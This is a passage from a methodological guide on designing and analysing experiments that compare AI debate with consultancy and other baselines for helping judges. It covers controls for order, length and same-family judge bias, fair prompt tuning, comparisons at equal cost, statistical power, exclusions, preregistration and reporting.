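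The basic control is to randomise the answer order for each question. Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders left average accuracy unchanged and only slightly reduced its variance, but running both on a sample of questions is still useful for seeing how many verdicts change. The order of the speakers should be randomised separately.

### Argument length

A long argument can seem more thorough than a short one even if it contains no more information. This effect mostly cancels out when two debaters write equally long arguments. In consultancy, the judge sees only one side, so a longer argument may make the judge more likely to accept the consultant's answer, whether it is right or wrong.

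Liu and colleagues tested length by rewriting one side of a debate to be wordier. This moved verdicts towards that side by an estimated 11.1 points (95% interval −0.8 to 22.3), so the effect could be zero. The wordier side also received an extra supporting reason, so even this estimate may not reflect length alone. When they pooled wordiness with three other rhetorical tactics, such as jargon and logical fallacies, the shift was 8.6 points (2.9 to 14.2). They kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six model judges, so an average attempt at manipulation might have a smaller effect.

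An experimenter can separate the effects of length and quality by padding an argument without adding information and, in a second test, cutting a complete argument short. A judge who only cares about length will prefer the longer version in both tests. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used this design on answers to questions. Three judges preferred padded answers, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where 0 means no preference. A Claude judge slightly preferred the unpadded answers (−0.12) but still recognised 96% of the truncated answers as worse. Correlating length with verdicts can't separate the two effects, because longer answers are often better.

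The main experiment uses a word limit as its control. The limit should apply to each speaker and to the total the judge reads, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

### Text from the judge's own model family

A model judge may favor text from models made by its own developer, perhaps because the style is familiar. This matters most when an experiment compares debaters from different developers, but it can also bias a comparison between debate and consultancy. If both debaters are copies of one model, the preference helps them about equally, but a consultant from the judge's developer has no opponent to offset the advantage.

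*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simple measure:

family preference = win rate with a judge from the same family − average win rate with other judges.

If a Gemini judge chooses Gemini's critiques in 60% of comparisons and other judges choose them in 52%, the Gemini judge's self-preference is 8 percentage points. Subtracting the other judges' rate accounts for the possibility that Gemini's critiques are better.

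The evidence doesn't support assuming a particular size, or even direction, for a judge's bias about its own or its family's output. On this measure, a Qwen judge scored −2.8 points, meaning it was slightly harder on its own family than the other judges were. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own text, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient towards their own families.

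The cheapest control is to give the same transcripts to a second judge from another developer. A fuller design pairs every judge with every strong model, so the analysis can separate the effects of a judge's strictness, a debater's skill and a judge's preference for models from its own family.

### Prompt tuning

Experimenters tend to work hardest on the method they are developing. If they try ten prompts for debate and one for the baseline, debate gets ten chances at a high score. Suppose the ten prompts are equally good and each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will then be about 3 points too high on average.

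Tuning the prompt for only one method could have misled Elasky and colleagues. In the rerun described earlier, they removed the sceptical instructions from their judge's prompt because the judge sometimes invented a bug and rejected a correct program that the critic had also endorsed. If they had changed the instructions for debate alone, they would have reported a gain of 15.5 points instead of 7.3. With a larger judge and the simpler instructions for both methods, the gain was 1.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

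A fair procedure is to allow the same number of prompt versions for each protocol, choose among them using questions that aren't in the final test, and then stop changing them. The final results should cover at least two reasonable judge prompts.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

A debate requires more model output than a single answer, and the extra computation might have helped just as much if used another way. The table gives Elasky and colleagues' cost estimates for the larger Qwen pair on code. They don't include writing the original solution.

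| What the judge reads | Tokens per problem | Cost per problem | Judge's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 21,100 | $0.016 | 66.1 |
| Solution and the proposer's defence | 38,000 | $0.035 | 69.2 |
| Solution and one critique | 30,600 | $0.021 | 84.6 |
| Full debate | 60,300 | $0.059 | 83.3 |

In the three pairs where debate helped, removing the rebuttals changed almost nothing except the cost, which fell sharply. A single critique cost about a third as much as the full debate in the Qwen pair, $0.13 instead of $0.49 with the Gemini models, and $0.76 instead of $1.55 with the Opus models. A team could therefore buy two to four critiques for the price of one debate, though Elasky and colleagues didn't test whether several critiques are better than one. They also point out that rebuttals might still be useful in training, where the debaters learn from them.

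Another way to spend the money is majority voting. For the price of a full debate in the table, the judge could assess the bare solution three times and return the more common verdict. If each verdict is right 70% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority is right

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

of the time. A model asked three times tends to repeat its mistakes, so the real gain will usually be smaller, and the experimenter has to measure it. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Huang and colleagues in which models that debated reasoning problems did no better than majority voting over the same number of responses. Those models were trying to improve their own answers, not to inform a weaker judge, but the comparison is just as necessary here.

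A third option is to add consultants. Elasky and colleagues found that a second consultant didn't close the gap with debate on their code tasks, and they have not yet run a comparison at equal cost on the logic puzzles.

When the judges are people, their time is usually the main expense. Participants in the chat experiment in *Confirmation bias* spent about 65 minutes on the tutorial, four questions and some final tests, and received £18.16. That is £4.54 per question, far more than the models' output would cost. If judging a debate takes 12 minutes and judging a solution alone takes 4, a fair experiment compares one person who reads the debate with three people who read the solution and vote.

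The resource to hold equal when comparing protocols depends on what is scarce. A developer with plenty of computing power but few qualified judges should compare protocols at equal judge time, while one who uses model judges should compare them at equal total cost. Recording both judge time and total cost lets readers make either comparison.

### How many questions an experiment needs

Even a perfectly controlled experiment can show a difference by chance. If a judge is right on a share *a* of *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is

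1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*).

Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions from each data set. With that many questions and an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is 7.5 points either way. If the experimenter tests two protocols on separate sets of 128 questions, the margin for the difference between them is √2 times as large, or 10.6 points.

Using the same questions for both protocols reduces the margin, because a hard question lowers both scores. Only the questions on which exactly one protocol gives the right verdict affect the difference. If *d* is the share of such questions and the two protocols are about equally accurate, the margin for the difference is

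1.96 × √(*d* / *n*).

With *d* at 15%, the margin is 6.7 points, so a 5-point gain on 128 questions is still within it. For example, debate might be right and the baseline wrong on 13 questions, and the reverse on 6. Tossing a coin 19 times gives a split at least this uneven about 17% of the time.

Before starting, an experimenter should work out how many questions are needed to detect a gain of a given size. Power is the chance of getting a statistically significant result if the gain is real. For 80% power to detect a gain of *δ*, the number of questions is approximately

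*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / *δ*².

If *d* is 15%, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 470 questions, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 2,900. If each protocol were tested on a separate set of questions, detecting a rise from 75% to 80% would take almost 1,100 questions per protocol. A small pilot can provide an estimate of *d*.

Macro-F1 has no such simple formula, so Elasky and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They drew tasks at random from their results, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the original size, then calculated the difference between the protocols on that set. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. The intervals given earlier for the five pairs come from this method.

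### Repeated judges and questions

These formulas assume that each verdict is a separate piece of evidence. If 20 people judge the same 50 questions, they produce 1,000 verdicts, but a misleading question will fool many of them at once. When *m* verdicts share a question and have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number for estimating accuracy is

total verdicts / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

A correlation of only 0.1 between verdicts on the same question reduces the 1,000 verdicts to the equivalent of about 345 independent ones. Adding judges helps less and less because the experiment still covers only 50 questions. Liu and colleagues avoided repeated judges by giving each person one debate, but their results still depend on four stories.

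A mixed model handles both kinds of repetition. It estimates the effect of the protocol while allowing some judges to be better than others and some questions to be harder. *Confirmation bias* planned such models, with an adjustment for each participant and each question. Some failed to converge, meaning the software couldn't find stable estimates, probably because each person had answered only four questions. The paper reports the planned models where possible, alongside simpler ones without the adjustments.

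The simpler models are easier to fit, but they treat related verdicts as independent and can make a result look too certain. An alternative is a bootstrap that resamples whole questions, or whole people, with all their verdicts. The same person shouldn't judge a question under two protocols, because they may remember it. Different people can judge it under each protocol, and researchers can still compare the results question by question.

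### Many comparisons

An experiment with several judges, tasks and protocols allows many comparisons. If there are no real differences, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

Holm's correction limits this risk. The experimenter sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Elasky and colleagues' five main comparisons gave two p-values below 0.001, then 0.003, 0.234 and 0.930. The limits are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three results are significant and the last two aren't. The paper contains about 30 comparisons, which Elasky and colleagues grouped into separate exploratory families without correcting across them, so the smaller results need more caution.

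Another approach is to choose one main comparison in advance. Liu and colleagues planned to test their four tactics together first. The combined test was significant (p = 0.002), although none of the four tactics was significant separately, even before correction.

### Discarded outputs and excluded people

Models sometimes run out of time or return a verdict that the software can't read. Suppose this happens in 10 of 100 debates, and the judge is right in 72 of the other 90. Debate scores 80% if the failures are dropped and 72% if they are counted as wrong, so it beats a baseline that scores 75% on all 100 questions only if the failures are dropped.

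Elasky and colleagues compared protocols only on questions where every protocol had produced a valid result, and excluded fewer than 5% of questions from any data set. This prevents a protocol from being scored on an easier set of questions than the others because it failed to produce valid results on the hard ones. But if failures are common, the remaining questions may be unusually easy. With the simpler judge prompt, the share of readable verdicts in the gpt-oss debates fell from over 99% to 87%. A team that sees a drop like this should fix the format and rerun the failed cases, or report the score both with and without them.

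Excluding people raises the same problem. *Confirmation bias* excluded participants who averaged less than two minutes per question or failed more than three comprehension questions about the instructions. The researchers set both rules in advance and recruited replacements until they had 192 people. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of their 400 participants for reading too fast or failing a question about the story.

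Excluding participants who fail a comprehension test on the instructions is safer than excluding them for reading too fast or forgetting the story, because they take the test before the protocol can influence them. Reading speed and memory may depend on which debate a person got. A wordy debate might lead more people to skim, and excluding them would leave only its most patient readers. The experimenter should therefore report the number of exclusions for each protocol and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

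### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. The plan fixes the main comparison, the sample size, the exclusion rules and the analysis, so the experimenter can't change them after seeing which choices favour a method.

The plan for the chat experiment in *Confirmation bias* listed eight hypotheses and the statistical test for each. The researchers chose 192 participants because they calculated that this number would give them 85% power to detect a small effect on their key question, whether people with the model would beat the model alone. They later found logical errors in the plan, corrected them and described the changes in an appendix. They also labelled their unplanned tests as exploratory.

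A preregistered experiment can still produce unexpected findings. The large effect of speaking order in Liu and colleagues' experiment was not among their hypotheses, and it may be their most important result. But a new experiment should confirm it, preferably with more stories.

### What to publish

Rerunning an experiment from its description alone may be impossible. By the time Suttle and Lillis wanted to add the test with reversed parties, Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro. They had to use Gemini 3.1 Pro and repeat the original trials with it for a valid comparison. Even a model that is still available won't write the same debate twice, which is why Liu and colleagues released all 68 of their debates.

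Others will need the following to check or repeat the work:

- every prompt, including the rejected versions, and how many versions the team tried for each protocol
- the exact model versions, providers, dates and settings, including any limit on reasoning
- the questions and answer key, with the order of answers and speakers in each trial
- the complete transcripts, including failed and discarded outputs
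- each verdict with its question, protocol and an anonymous label for the judge, and the judge's confidence and time if recorded
- the tokens and money spent on each protocol
- the preregistered plan, a list of departures from it, and the analysis code

The transcripts are especially useful because researchers can test new judges on old debates. Elasky and colleagues tested a larger judge and a simpler prompt this way, without generating new arguments.
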